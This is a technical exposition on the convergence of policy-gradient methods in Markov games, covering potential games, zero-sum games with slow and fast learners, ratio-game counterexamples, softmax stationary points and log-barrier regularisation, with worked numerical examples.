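Convergence with sampled gradients is also better than the early theory suggested. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) shows that in one-state problems softmax policy gradient converges at any constant learning rate, even one so large that the expected reward oscillates or plateaus for a while. The mean gap eventually falls like $(\log T)/T$.

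For NPG, *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient* (2026) considers tasks of $H$ steps and an agent that can sample the outcome of any action in any state. With a constant step size $\eta\le1/(4H^2)$ and $m\ge2$ samples per state, action and time step in each iteration, the expected gap of the last policy is at most

$$\frac{H\log|\mathcal A|}{\eta T}+\frac{30\,\eta H^2}{m}\sum_{t=1}^T\frac1t .$$

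The first term is the comparator term from the exact proof, and the second is the error due to noise. Two samples are enough if $\eta$ is small and $T$ is large. The total is then of order $|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|H^4\log|\mathcal A|/\epsilon^2$ samples, up to a further logarithmic factor, and a matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can do much better.

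## Gradient domination with two or more learners

The single-agent proof for projected gradient ascent combined two facts. Gradient ascent on a smooth function finds a point where no direction gives much first-order gain, and gradient domination makes every such point nearly optimal. In a Markov game, gradient domination still holds for each player separately, but gradient ascent may not find such a point, because the players' gradients need not come from a single function. In potential games, the potential provides that function. In zero-sum games, the earliest theorem relied on one player learning far faster than the other.

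### Stationary policies and equilibria

Fix the policies of everyone except player $i$. Player $i$ then faces its averaged MDP, and the performance difference lemma holds there with the averaged advantage in place of the ordinary one. The three steps from that lemma to gradient domination need no other change. For any Markov game and any alternative policy $\pi_i'$, *Gradient play in stochastic games* obtains

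$$V_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})-V_i(\pi)\;\le\;\Big\|\frac{d^{\pi_i',\pi_{-i}}}{d^{\pi}}\Big\|_\infty\max_{\bar\pi_i}\,(\bar\pi_i-\pi_i)^\top\nabla_{\pi_i}V_i(\pi).$$

All players must observe the full state. Otherwise the other players' actions could depend on information hidden from player $i$, and the problem player $i$ faces after averaging over those actions would no longer be an MDP.

A joint policy is stationary if no player has a first-order gain from changing its own policy. If every joint policy visits every state with positive probability, the ratio in the inequality is finite, so every stationary joint policy is a Nash equilibrium. The converse always holds, so the two sets are then the same. This equivalence depends on the direct parameterisation, since softmax policies have further stationary points that are not equilibria. It also depends on the finite setting. *Gradient play in stochastic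 games* cites earlier work on one-shot games with continuous actions, where a stationary point need not be an equilibrium.

The mismatch coefficient is harder to bound with several learners than with one. For a single agent, it compares the starting distribution with the distribution of states that one optimal policy visits. In a game, a player's best response changes whenever the other players learn, so a convergence proof needs a bound that covers the best responses to every policy the others might adopt during training.

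A more serious loss is that the inequality compares $\pi$ only with policies that one player can reach alone. Suppose two players share the following rewards:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 |

If $x$ and $y$ are the players' probabilities of playing B, both receive $(1-x)(1-y)+10xy$ on average. The first player's gradient is $11y-1$ and the second's is $11x-1$. When both always play A, each gradient is $-1$, so neither player can gain by moving towards B on its own. The pair is therefore stationary and earns 1, although (B, B) earns 10. It would still be stationary if the 10 were replaced by 1,000. A central learner that picks the joint action would gain 9 by switching from (A, A) to (B, B).

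Few starting points lead to the poor equilibrium in this game. With small steps, the players end up there if $x+y<2/11$ at the start, which happens about 1.7% of the time if they draw $x$ and $y$ uniformly at random. The game has a third equilibrium at $x=y=1/11$, worth only 10/11, but any small joint move towards A or B leads away from it.

*Gradient play in stochastic games* proves that, in every Markov game, gradient play converges to a strict equilibrium if it starts close enough to one. In a strict equilibrium, any deviation makes the deviating player worse off, and the policies are always deterministic. Near the equilibrium, each player's equilibrium action is the best one in every state by a clear margin, so the gradients keep pointing the same way and the projection puts the players exactly on the equilibrium after finitely many steps. The theorem covers only a small region. With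 the rewards above divided by 10 to fit its assumptions, the region includes starting points where each player chooses B with probability up to about 0.0008, but any two probabilities below $1/11$, or about 0.09, lead to (A, A).

Farther from equilibrium there is no such result for general games, because the players can circle, as they do in matching pennies.

### Potential games: everyone climbs one function

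In a Markov potential game, player $i$'s value $V_i$ equals the potential $\Phi$ plus a term that depends only on the other players' policies. The gradient with respect to player $i$'s own policy is therefore the same for $V_i$ as for $\Phi$. A joint policy consists of one probability distribution for each player and state, so projecting each distribution separately gives the same result as projecting the joint policy. When all players take a projected gradient step on their own values with the same step size, they therefore jointly take one projected gradient step on $\Phi$, without needing to know $\Phi$.

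The rest is the single-agent argument for smooth functions. Leonardos and colleagues show that the gradient of $\Phi$ is Lipschitz with constant $L=2n\gamma A_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^3$ for $n$ players with at most $A_{\max}$ actions each. With step size $1/L$, every step raises $\Phi$ by at least $L/2$ times the squared distance that the joint policy moves. Since $\Phi$ is bounded, some step must be short. A short step means that little first-order gain is left for anyone, and gradient domination, applied to each player in turn, then bounds the Nash gap. Some iterate is an $\epsilon$-Nash equilibrium within

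$$T=\frac{16\,n\gamma\,D^2|\mathcal S|A_{\max}\Phi_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^5\epsilon^2}$$

steps, where $\Phi_{\max}$ bounds the potential and $D$ is now the largest mismatch for any joint policy. Take the earlier task with 100 states, 4 actions, $\gamma=0.9$, $D=10$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, and let two players share it with a potential of at most 10. The bound is about $1.2\times10^{14}$ steps. The single-agent bound for projected gradient ascent was $2.3\times10^{14}$, so the second learner costs almost nothing here beyond the stricter meaning of $D$.

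*Gradient play in stochastic games* reaches the same order with a bound on the mean of the squared gaps, which is a guarantee for a randomly chosen iterate, and also proves that the gap goes to zero in the limit. Its bound grows with the sum of the players' action counts. For ten players with four actions each, the sum is 40, while a central learner choosing among joint actions would have $4^{10}$ actions, more than a million. The central learner can reach the global optimum, but the independent players are guaranteed only an equilibrium, and which one they reach depends on where they start. Strict equilibria are exactly the strict local maxima of $\Phi$, and equilibria in which every action has positive probability are saddle points.

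For one agent, later analyses improved the iteration bound from $1/\epsilon^2$ to $1/\epsilon$, but their argument does not carry over directly to potential games. In both settings, each step raises the objective by at least a constant times the squared gap. In an MDP, the gap $\delta_t$ is also the difference between the objective and its maximum, so $\delta_{t+1}\le\delta_t-c\,\delta_t^2$ for some constant $c$, and $\delta_t$ shrinks like $1/t$. In a potential game, the Nash gap can be close to zero while $\Phi$ is far below its maximum, as it is near (A, A). The argument then bounds only the sum of the squared gaps, which gives $1/\epsilon^2$.

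The dependence on the number of states is easier to remove. In *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games*, Ding, Wei and colleagues (2022) drop the visitation weight from the gradient because it slows learning in rarely visited states. Each player adds $\eta\bar Q_i(s,\cdot)$ to its action probabilities in every state and projects the result back, which is policy mirror descent with squared Euclidean distance. Their bound is again of order $1/\epsilon^2$ but does not depend explicitly on the number of states. It still depends, through mismatch coefficients, on how hard remote states are to reach.

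In a weighted potential game, a player's gain equals the change in $\Phi$ times a fixed positive factor, and the theorem still holds with different constants. In an ordinal potential game, the player's gain and the change in $\Phi$ are only guaranteed to have the same sign. Leonardos and colleagues could not bound the smoothness of $\Phi$ in this case, so they prove convergence in the limit for differentiable $\Phi$ but give no rate.

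Sampling raises the exponent of $1/\epsilon$ to 6, and the two original analyses derive it differently. In the analysis by Leonardos and colleagues, each player estimates its gradient with REINFORCE, using one episode per update. The estimate's variance grows as action probabilities approach zero, so players mix in uniformly random actions with weight $\alpha=\epsilon^2$. The variance is then of order $1/\alpha$, and keeping the noise below the required accuracy takes a step size of order $\epsilon^2\alpha=\epsilon^4$. At that step size, the players need order $1/(\epsilon^2\cdot\epsilon^4)=1/\epsilon^6$ episodes.

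In *Gradient play in stochastic games*, the players instead keep their policies fixed for order $1/\epsilon^4$ time steps. Each player estimates the rewards and transitions of its averaged MDP from its own data, computes $\bar Q_i$ and the visitation distribution, and takes one gradient step. This takes order $1/\epsilon^2$ rounds, so the total is again order $1/\epsilon^6$ samples. The players discard their data after every round because the next update changes the averaged MDP, whereas a single agent can keep old data because its transition probabilities never change. Ding and colleagues later proved that order $1/\epsilon^5$ samples suffice with linear function approximation.

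An experiment by Leonardos and colleagues suggests that these constants are very pessimistic. Eight agents repeatedly chose among four facilities. All of them preferred to be where other agents were, but when more than four chose the same facility, the game moved to a state with much lower rewards and stayed there until the agents spread out evenly. The theorem requires a step size of about $1.6\times10^{-8}$ in this setting. The agents used $10^{-4}$, some 6,000 times as much, and learned the expected equilibrium in all ten runs. Their policies also converged when each agent had its own randomly drawn step size. At $10^{-3}$, they no longer converged consistently.

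### Zero-sum games: a slow player and a fast one

In a zero-sum game, one player's policy $x$ minimises a value $V(x,y)$ and the other's policy $y$ maximises it. Gradient domination holds for each player, so for fixed $y$ a near-stationary $x$ is nearly a best response, and likewise for $y$ when $x$ is fixed. All equilibria have the same value $V^\star$, so the players cannot converge to a poor equilibrium like (A, A), but they may not converge at all.

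Daskalakis and colleagues found no existing optimisation theorem that would prove convergence from this two-sided condition. The related two-sided Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition gives a linear rate, but zero-sum Markov games do not satisfy it. In their own proof, the minimising player learns much more slowly than the maximising one. Treating the players unequally has an older precedent. As they recount, Anne Condon showed in 1990 that in simple stochastic games, where only one player acts in each state, the players can cycle forever if both use policy iteration or both keep switching to best responses. They converge if one uses policy iteration and the other best responds.

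To measure how hard the states are to reach, Daskalakis and colleagues define the minimax mismatch coefficient

$$C_{\mathcal G}=\max\Big\{\max_{\pi_2}\min_{\pi_1\in\mathrm{BR}(\pi_2)}\Big\|\frac{d^{\pi_1,\pi_2}_\rho}{\rho}\Big\|_\infty,\;\max_{\pi_1}\min_{\pi_2\in\mathrm{BR}(\pi_1)}\Big\|\frac{d^{\pi_1,\pi_2}_\rho}{\rho}\Big\|_\infty\Big\},$$

where $\mathrm{BR}(\pi_2)$ is the set of best responses to $\pi_2$. One player may do anything, but the other has to respond optimally, and if it has several best responses, the one with the best coverage counts. This is weaker than asking for coverage under all pairs of policies. In their example, the players' two choices in a first state lead to one of four others, and the starting distribution leaves out exactly one of these four. Reaching it takes a mistake by both players at once. The ratio over all pairs of policies is therefore infinite, while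 $C_{\mathcal G}$ is finite. Ding and colleagues use the same name for a different quantity, in which the maximum runs over all policies and the reference distribution is the most favourable one.

The theorem has both players run REINFORCE with direct parameterisation and some random exploration. For accuracy $\epsilon$, the slow player's step size is of order $\epsilon^{10.5}$ and the fast player's of order $\epsilon^6$. After polynomially many episodes, the slow player's policies $x^{(1)},\dots,x^{(N)}$ satisfy

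$$\mathbb E\Big[\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\max_{\pi_2}V_\rho(x^{(i)},\pi_2)\Big]-V^\star\le\epsilon .$$

The proof follows the slow player's worst-case value $g(x)=\max_yV(x,y)$. If the fast player always gave a best response $y^\star$, the slow player would be running stochastic gradient descent on $g$. Gradient domination makes this a good function to descend. Since $\min_{x'}V(x',y^\star)$ is at most $V^\star$,

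$$g(x)-V^\star\;\le\;V(x,y^\star)-\min_{x'}V(x',y^\star),$$

and the right-hand side is small whenever the slow player has little first-order gain against $y^\star$. But $g$ has kinks where the best response jumps. The proof therefore works with a smoothed version, the Moreau envelope, whose value at $x$ is the minimum over $x'$ of $g(x')$ plus a multiple of the squared distance between $x$ and $x'$. With exact best responses, standard results bring its gradient below $\epsilon$ in order $1/\epsilon^4$ steps.

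We must still show that the fast player is close to a best response. Its gradient steps reduce its shortfall in value, again by gradient domination, and the slow player's moves increase it. If the slow player moves little enough in each episode, the shortfall stays small on average. The fast player needs to be close only in value, so its policy may be far from any particular best response.

With gradient noise of constant variance, the same proof works for step sizes of order $\epsilon^8$ and $\epsilon^4$. Exploration weights of order $\epsilon$ for the slow player and $\epsilon^2$ for the fast one increase the variance of REINFORCE, and this turns the step sizes into $\epsilon^{8+2+0.5}$ and $\epsilon^{4+2}$. At $\epsilon=0.1$ the fast player's step is about 30,000 times as long as the slow player's, even before the constants. With $A$ for the larger of the two action counts, the full bound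 on the number of episodes is of order

$$\frac{A^{10.75}\,|\mathcal S|^{1.25}\,C_{\mathcal G}^{17.5}}{\epsilon^{12.5}\,\zeta^{48.5}},$$

where $\zeta$ is the smallest stopping probability. For 100 states, 4 actions, $C_{\mathcal G}=10$ and $\epsilon=\zeta=0.1$, this is about $10^{87}$. Daskalakis and colleagues did not try to optimise the exponents and expected that others could improve them. The theorem matters because the bound is polynomial at all.

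Matching pennies shows why only the slow player gets a guarantee. Suppose the slow player wants the coins to differ and plays heads with probability $q$. Its worst-case loss is $|2q-1|$. A fast opponent who responds exactly plays heads when $q>1/2$ and tails when $q<1/2$, so the slow player drifts towards $1/2$ and then hovers around it. The fast player keeps switching between two deterministic policies, and an opponent who knew the current one could win every round. Both players can obtain good policies by running the procedure twice and exchanging roles for the second run, which doubles the training.

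### Learning at equal speed: the ratio game

The extragradient method is a natural candidate for an update that would let both players learn at the same speed. Each player takes a trial step along its gradient, recomputes the gradient at the point that the two trial steps reach, and then applies this second gradient from where it started. In matching pennies, this makes the players' strategies spiral inward instead of circling. Daskalakis and colleagues asked whether the method also works in about the simplest proper Markov game.

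John von Neumann's ratio game has one state. In each round, actions $a$ and $b$ produce a reward $R_{ab}$ and end the game with probability $S_{ab}$. The value satisfies $V=x^\top Ry+(1-x^\top Sy)V$, because after a round that does not end the game the players are back where they began. Hence

$$V(x,y)=\frac{x^\top Ry}{x^\top Sy}.$$

This function is in general neither convex in $x$ nor concave in $y$. For problems of that kind, the only general tool that Daskalakis and colleagues knew for proving last-iterate convergence of extragradient was the Minty condition. Write $z=(x,y)$ and $F(z)=(\nabla_xV,-\nabla_yV)$, so that the players jointly move in the direction $-F(z)$. The condition requires a point $z^\star$ with

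$$\langle F(z),z-z^\star\rangle\ge0\quad\text{for all }z,$$

which means that the players' joint direction of movement never points away from $z^\star$. Matching pennies satisfies it with equality everywhere.

The ratio game can violate it. The following instance belongs to the family that Daskalakis and colleagues use as their counterexample. The minimising player chooses the row, and only the row affects when the game stops:

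| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Stopping probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | −1 | 0.1 | 1/2 |
| Row 2 | −0.1 | 0 | 1 |

Let $p$ be the probability of row 1 and $q$ that of column 1. Then

$$V=\frac{0.1(p-q)-pq}{1-p/2},$$

and the only equilibrium is $p=q=0$. Now start at the opposite corner, $p=q=1$. The row player collects −1 per round for two rounds on average and would like to raise $p$ further, with a gradient of $-3.8$. The column player wants to leave column 1, and its gradient is $-2.2$. The inner product in the Minty condition is $-3.8+2.2=-1.6$, so the joint direction points away from the equilibrium. The row player's pull is the stronger one because row 1 also prolongs the game. For this family the condition fails for every choice of $z^\star$, so picking a different reference point doesn't help.

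Extragradient still converged to the equilibrium when Daskalakis and colleagues started it from this corner in a game of the same family, with step size 0.01. In a second, randomly generated ratio game, where the Minty condition fails even arbitrarily close to the equilibrium, it converged more slowly and with oscillations. Random games with several states behaved similarly. They therefore posed the open problem of whether extragradient with a constant step size converges in its last iterate for every ratio game whose stopping probabilities have a positive lower bound. A proof that it does would give an algorithm without fast and slow roles.

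One approach weakens the Minty condition by letting the inner product be negative, as long as it stays above $-c\,\|F(z)\|^2$ for a suitable constant $c$. *Efficient Methods for Structured Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Optimization* (2020) shows that this weaker condition holds in the game above if 0.49 replaces 0.1. That instance is mild, since the two pulls at $p=q=1$ are 3.02 and 2.98 and almost cancel. The paper's algorithm also assumes unconstrained variables, while probabilities are constrained. A later variant of extragradient removes this limitation and has a rate of order $1/\sqrt T$, according to *Accelerated Algorithms for Constrained Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Optimization and Comonotone Inclusion* (2022).

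However, the weakened condition does not seem to explain the harder cases. *Solving Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Problems exhibiting Weak Minty Solutions* (2022) reports experiments on a ratio game where the Minty condition fails in every neighbourhood of the solution. Several extragradient-type methods still converged well, although the estimated constant was far outside the range the theory allows.

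A different generalisation does cover the counterexample. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2023), in *Optimistic Policy Gradient in Multi-Player Markov Games with a Single Controller*, allow a positive weight on each player's part of the inner product, and the weight may vary with the policies. In the game above, a suitable weight for the row player is the current stopping probability, $1-p/2$. This offsets the extra pull that comes from prolonging the game, and the weighted inner product becomes

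$$\frac{0.1\,(p+q-pq/2)}{1-p/2},$$

which is positive everywhere except at the equilibrium. At $p=q=1$ it is 0.3, compared with $-1.6$ before.

The construction works for every ratio game in which one player alone controls the stopping probability, and more generally for zero-sum Markov games in which one player alone controls the transitions. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that optimistic gradient descent, a close relative of extragradient, reaches an $\epsilon$-Nash equilibrium of such games in on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ iterations with exact gradients. Both players use the method symmetrically, so neither has to learn more slowly than the other. The original question about extragradient appears to be open for ratio games in which both players influence the stopping probability. Other variants of policy gradient have last-iterate guarantees in zero-sum Markov games, as Ding and colleagues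 note, but they change more than the order in which the players evaluate their gradients.

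## Softmax policies in potential games

In the convergence theorems for potential games so far, the players adjust their action probabilities directly and project the result after every step. Softmax policies, which need no projection, are more common in practice. Independent players who use them still increase the potential $\Phi$ together, but they can stall at policies that are not equilibria.

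### Stationary policies that are not equilibria

Player $i$'s gradient is the single-agent formula with the averaged advantage:

$$\frac{\partial V_i}{\partial\theta_{s,a}}=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,d^{\pi}(s)\,\pi_i(a\mid s)\,\bar A_i(s,a).$$

At a deterministic joint policy, all these derivatives are zero. The actions a player never takes have zero probability, and the action it always takes has zero advantage, because its value is the player's average value. Every deterministic joint policy is therefore stationary, however bad it is. In the earlier game where both players earn 1 at (A, A) and 10 at (B, B), suppose the first player always plays A and the second always plays B. They earn nothing, and the first player would gain 10 by switching. With the direct parameterisation, the first player's gradient is 10. Softmax multiplies this gradient by $x(1-x)$, where $x$ is the first player's probability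 of B, so it is zero at $x = 0$.

Players with finite parameters never reach such a point exactly, but near it their gradients are tiny, as they are for a single agent.

Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Decentralized Softmax Gradient Play*, measure this danger by the least probability that any player gives to its currently best actions in any state:

$$c(\pi)=\min_{i,s}\;\sum_{a\,\in\,\arg\max\bar Q_i(s,\cdot)}\pi_i(a\mid s).$$

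They prove that player $i$'s possible gain from deviating is at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{|\mathcal A_i|}\,M}{c(\pi)}\,\big\|\nabla_{\theta_i}V_i(\pi)\big\|_2,\qquad M=\sup_{\pi}\max_s\frac{1}{d^{\pi}(s)}.$$

This is a non-uniform Łojasiewicz inequality, a form of gradient domination whose constant depends on the policy. By the performance difference lemma, the gain is at most the largest averaged advantage divided by $1-\gamma$. The gradient contains the same advantage, multiplied by the visitation weight and by the probability of the best action. Dividing by these two factors produces $M$ and $1/c$, respectively. The constant $M$ is finite only if the visitation weights of all policies stay above some positive number. If play starts uniformly over 100 states and $\gamma=0.9$, then $M$ is at most 1,000.

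At a stationary policy, $c$ is either 0 or 1. If a player gives positive probability to a best action in some state, that action has zero advantage by stationarity, so no action in that state is better than the player's average. When this holds for every player and state, the policy is an equilibrium, the players use only best actions, and $c=1$. Otherwise some player never takes its best actions in some state, and $c=0$.

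Mei and colleagues proved the single-agent version, in which $c$ refers to an optimal action that stays the same throughout training. In a game, a player's best action depends on what the other players currently do, so the player's policy may give an action very little probability by the time it becomes the best one.

### The convergence rate

Zhang and colleagues first prove convergence without a rate. Softmax gradient ascent converges to a Nash equilibrium if $M$ is finite, the stationary policies are isolated, and the step size is at most $(1-\gamma)^3/(6n)$, where $n$ is the number of players. A stationary policy is isolated if it has a neighbourhood that contains no other stationary policy.

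The single-agent theorem does not need this assumption, because the value of every state rises steadily and so the Q-values have limits. In a potential game, only $\Phi$ is sure to rise. A player's averaged Q-values can go up and down as the others learn, and if the stationary policies form a continuous set, the players might drift along it forever. Such a set exists whenever one player has two equally good actions at a deterministic equilibrium, because every mixture of the two is also stationary.

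Zhang and colleagues believe that the assumption is stronger than necessary, but they could not remove it. *Independent Policy Mirror Descent for Markov Potential Games* (2024) still lists its removal as future work and suggests regularisation as a possible approach. *Convergence and Price of Anarchy Guarantees of the Softmax Policy Gradient* (Chen, Zhang and Doan, 2022) also proves that tabular softmax gradient ascent converges to a Nash equilibrium in Markov potential games.

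The rate follows from the usual smoothness argument. The gradient of $\Phi$ is Lipschitz with constant $6n/(1-\gamma)^3$. With the inverse of this constant as the step size $\eta$, each step raises $\Phi$ by at least $\frac{\eta}{2}\|\nabla\Phi\|^2$. Let the potential earned per time step lie between $\phi_{\min}$ and $\phi_{\max}$. Then $\Phi$ can rise by at most $(\phi_{\max}-\phi_{\min})/(1-\gamma)$ in total, and the Łojasiewicz inequality turns the bound on the gradients into a bound on the Nash gaps:

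$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\text{gap}_t^2\;\le\;\frac{12\,n\,A_{\max}M^2(\phi_{\max}-\phi_{\min})}{(1-\gamma)^4\,c^2\,T}.$$

Here $A_{\max}$ is the largest number of actions of any player, and $c$ is now the infimum of $c(\pi_t)$ over the run. This infimum is positive because $c(\pi_t)$ is positive at every step and tends to 1 as the players approach an equilibrium. The proof uses the convergence theorem for this step, so the rate also assumes that stationary policies are isolated. For two players with 100 states, 4 actions each, a uniform start, $\gamma=0.9$, $\epsilon=0.1$ and a per-step potential between 0 and 1, the bound is about $10^{14}/c^2$ steps.

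The number of steps is therefore of order $1/(c^2\epsilon^2)$, compared with $1/(c^2\epsilon)$ for one agent. As with the direct parameterisation, more steps are needed because the inequality bounds only the Nash gap, not the distance to the highest potential, and the Nash gap can grow even while the potential rises.

### A game in which the best reply changes

Zhang and colleagues designed a one-state game to show how small $c$ can become. Both players receive the reward in the table:

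| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | −1 | 0.14 |
| Row 2 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Row 3 | 0.2 | −1 |

The only equilibrium is row 3 with column 1, which also gives the highest reward. With softmax policies, the game has seven stationary pairs: the six deterministic ones and one that mixes rows 1 and 3. All seven are isolated, so the convergence theorem applies.

Let $q$ be the probability of column 1. The expected rewards of the three rows are $0.14-1.14q$, $0.15+0.01q$ and $1.2q-1$. Under uniform play these are −0.43, 0.155 and −0.4, so row 2 is by far the best, because it is the only row with no reward of −1. Row 3 becomes better than row 2 only when $q$ exceeds $1.15/1.19$, or about 0.966. Once the first player has settled on row 2, $q$ rises slowly, because column 1 is better than column 2 by only 0.01.

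The effect is clearest under the natural policy gradient (NPG). The table shows its updates from uniform play with step size 5, as in the published experiment.

| Step | Probability of column 1 | Probability of row 3 | Best row | Nash gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.33 | 2 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.654 | $10^{-10}$ | 2 | 0.003 |
| 60 | 0.958 | $2\times10^{-26}$ | 2 | 0.0004 |
| 100 | 0.994 | $7\times10^{-25}$ | 3 | 0.033 |
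| 200 | 1.000 | $2\times10^{-16}$ | 3 | 0.040 |
| 400 | 1.000 | 0.98 | 3 | 0.001 |

Row 3 becomes the best reply at step 65, when its probability is about $2\times10^{-26}$. Until then $c$ depends on actions the players use often, but at this step it drops to row 3's probability. Each NPG step adds $5(1.19q-1.15)$ to the logarithm of the ratio of row 3's probability to row 2's. This logarithm has fallen to about −59 by step 65 and can rise by at most 0.2 per step afterwards, so row 3 needs more than 300 further steps to catch up. If the second player had played column 1 from the beginning, the first player would have put 99% probability on row 3 in 23 steps.

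Zhang and colleagues' measurements agree with this. NPG was stuck between roughly iterations 100 and 400, where the gradient and $c$ were both close to zero but the Nash gap was clearly positive. Ordinary softmax gradient ascent behaved similarly over a longer run, and the same difficulty appeared in examples with three and eight players. All the methods they tried did well when started close to a stable equilibrium.

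The Nash gap in the table grows a hundredfold between steps 60 and 200, although the players' reward never falls. A best-iterate guarantee with $\epsilon=0.001$ would already be met at step 60, long before the players find the equilibrium.

A single agent in a one-state problem cannot get into this situation from a uniform start. Its rewards are fixed, so the same action is best throughout, and Mei and colleagues show that under softmax gradient ascent the probability of that action never falls below one divided by the number of actions. With many states, $c$ can be tiny even for one agent, as the exponential lower bound of Li and colleagues implies. In the game, one state is enough for $c$ to be tiny, because the second player's learning reverses the ranking of the first player's actions.

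*Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) had already identified this weakness, showing that softmax policy gradient can perform poorly when the environment changes even slightly. The paper's method skips the derivative of the softmax, which removes the factor $\pi(a\mid s)$ from the update. It adapted faster than policy gradient in experiments on small poker games and the card game Goofspiel. With tabular policies and exact values, however, removing this factor gives the NPG update, which got stuck above. NPG's parameters add up all past advantages, so an action that was bad for a long time has a large deficit to make up.

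### How the log barrier removes c

The remedy that Zhang and colleagues analyse is the log barrier from the single-agent theory. Each player adds $\lambda\sum_{s,a}\log\pi_i(a\mid s)$ to its own objective. The modified game is still a potential game, because adding every player's barrier to $\Phi$ gives a potential for it. Player $i$'s gradient becomes

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,d^\pi(s)\,\pi_i(a\mid s)\,\bar A_i(s,a)+\lambda-\lambda|\mathcal A_i|\,\pi_i(a\mid s).$$

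Suppose the norm of this gradient is at most $\lambda$. Then each component is at most $\lambda$, and subtracting $\lambda$ from both sides leaves

$$\pi_i(a\mid s)\Big(\frac{d^\pi(s)\,\bar A_i(s,a)}{1-\gamma}-\lambda|\mathcal A_i|\Big)\le0.$$

The probability in front of the bracket is positive, so the bracket cannot be positive. The action's averaged advantage is therefore at most $(1-\gamma)\lambda|\mathcal A_i|M$, however rare the action is, and player $i$ can gain at most $\lambda|\mathcal A_i|M$ by deviating. The bound no longer contains the factor $c$. This step holds in any Markov game. The potential is needed only to show that the players reach a point where the gradient is small.

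With $\lambda=\epsilon/(MA_{\max})$ and a uniform start, some iterate is an $\epsilon$-Nash equilibrium within a number of steps of order

$$\frac{n\,A_{\max}^2M^2(\phi_{\max}-\phi_{\min})}{(1-\gamma)^4\epsilon^2}.$$

The theorem no longer assumes isolated stationary policies. Chen and colleagues also obtain a finite-time result with a log barrier. In the paper that contains the theorem above, Zhang and colleagues prove bounds for natural policy gradient with and without the barrier.

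The bound with the barrier has a factor of $A_{\max}^2$ in place of the $A_{\max}/c^2$ in the bound without it. From a uniform start, this hardly weakens the bound. If a player with $A_{\max}$ actions has a single best action in some state at the start, $c$ is at most $1/A_{\max}$, so the bound without a barrier grows at least like $A_{\max}^3$.

The barrier also introduces a bias, since it keeps the players from giving up bad actions completely. The experiment used $\lambda=0.003$ with one state and at most three actions, so by the argument above, any stationary point of the modified game has a Nash gap of at most 0.009. The plateau at row 2 and column 1 has a gap of 0.04, so it cannot be a stationary point of the modified game. Near the true equilibrium, the modified game has a stationary point with a Nash gap of about 0.006, where the first player chooses row 3 with probability about 0.92.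 In the experiment, the players with a barrier converged faster than those without, but to a slightly wrong policy. NPG with the barrier was also numerically unstable, because its update divides the barrier term by the action's probability. Zhang and colleagues had to limit each entry of the update to 1 in absolute value.

A player can compute its barrier gradient from its own policy alone when the barrier weights all states equally. This would not be possible if each state were weighted by how often the players visit it, because those frequencies depend on everyone's policies.

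Zhang and colleagues chose the log barrier over the more common entropy bonus because they could not prove equally strong results for entropy. The two differ most when an action is rare. For an action with probability $p$, the gradient of an entropy bonus with weight $\tau$ is $-\tau p(\log p+H)$, where $H$ is the policy's entropy, which goes to zero with $p$. At $p=2\times10^{-26}$ this gradient is about $10^{-24}\tau$, while the barrier still raises the action's probability with a gradient of almost $\lambda$. Zhang and colleagues stress that this does not make the barrier better in practice. NPG divides out the factor $p$, so the comparison is different there, and *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Methods for Potential Games* (2022) uses entropy to obtain finite-time convergence.

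The barrier has a further advantage when players see only the rewards of the actions they take. *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (2026) calls it more "stable" than entropy in this setting. A standard estimate of an action's payoff divides the observed reward by the action's probability $p$, so it can be as large as $1/p$. In mirror descent, the regulariser determines how strongly such an estimate moves the policy. The estimate's squared size, weighted accordingly, is of order $p^2\cdot(1/p)^2=1$ with the barrier but $p\cdot(1/p)^2=1/p$ with entropy. Because the barrier keeps this quantity bounded at every step, and not only on average as entropy does, the paper's convergence result holds with high probability and not just in expectation.

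Potential games do not inherently need regularisation. *Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (2026) notes that existing methods for Markov potential games reach polynomial sample complexity without it, and the theorems for the direct parameterisation are examples. Barriers are also used outside the softmax setting. *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints* (2025) applies one to potential games in which the players' choices must jointly satisfy constraints. The modified game again has a potential, but the barrier raises the number of steps from order $1/\epsilon^2$ to $1/\epsilon^3$, whereas for softmax policies a barrier leaves the exponent at 2.

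## Natural policy gradient in potential games

For a single agent, natural policy gradient (NPG) needs at most $2/((1-\gamma)^2\epsilon)$ steps to get within $\epsilon$ of the optimal value, regardless of the number of states and actions. In the 3-by-2 game it got stuck for about 300 steps, even though that game has only one state. The single-agent proof relies on both guaranteed improvement and a fixed comparator. In a potential game, small steps still guarantee improvement, but the comparator is no longer fixed, and the convergence bounds are much weaker.

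### The update

Player $i$'s softmax gradient contains the factor $d^\pi(s)\,\pi_i(a\mid s)$, and so does its Fisher information matrix. The two cancel as they do for one agent, which leaves

$$\pi_{i,t+1}(a\mid s)=\frac{\pi_{i,t}(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\big(\eta\bar A_{i,t}(s,a)/(1-\gamma)\big)}{Z_{i,t}(s)}.$$

Each player therefore runs multiplicative weights in every state, with its own averaged advantages as payoffs.

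*Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games* (Fox, McAleer and colleagues, 2021) shows that these separate updates together form one NPG step on the potential $\Phi$. Since the players choose independently, the log-probability of a joint action is a sum with one term per player. Any entry of the joint Fisher matrix that pairs two different players is the mean of a product of two independent, mean-zero quantities, so it is zero. The joint matrix is therefore block diagonal, with each player's own Fisher matrix as a block. With respect to a player's own parameters, the gradient of that player's value equals the gradient of $\Phi$.

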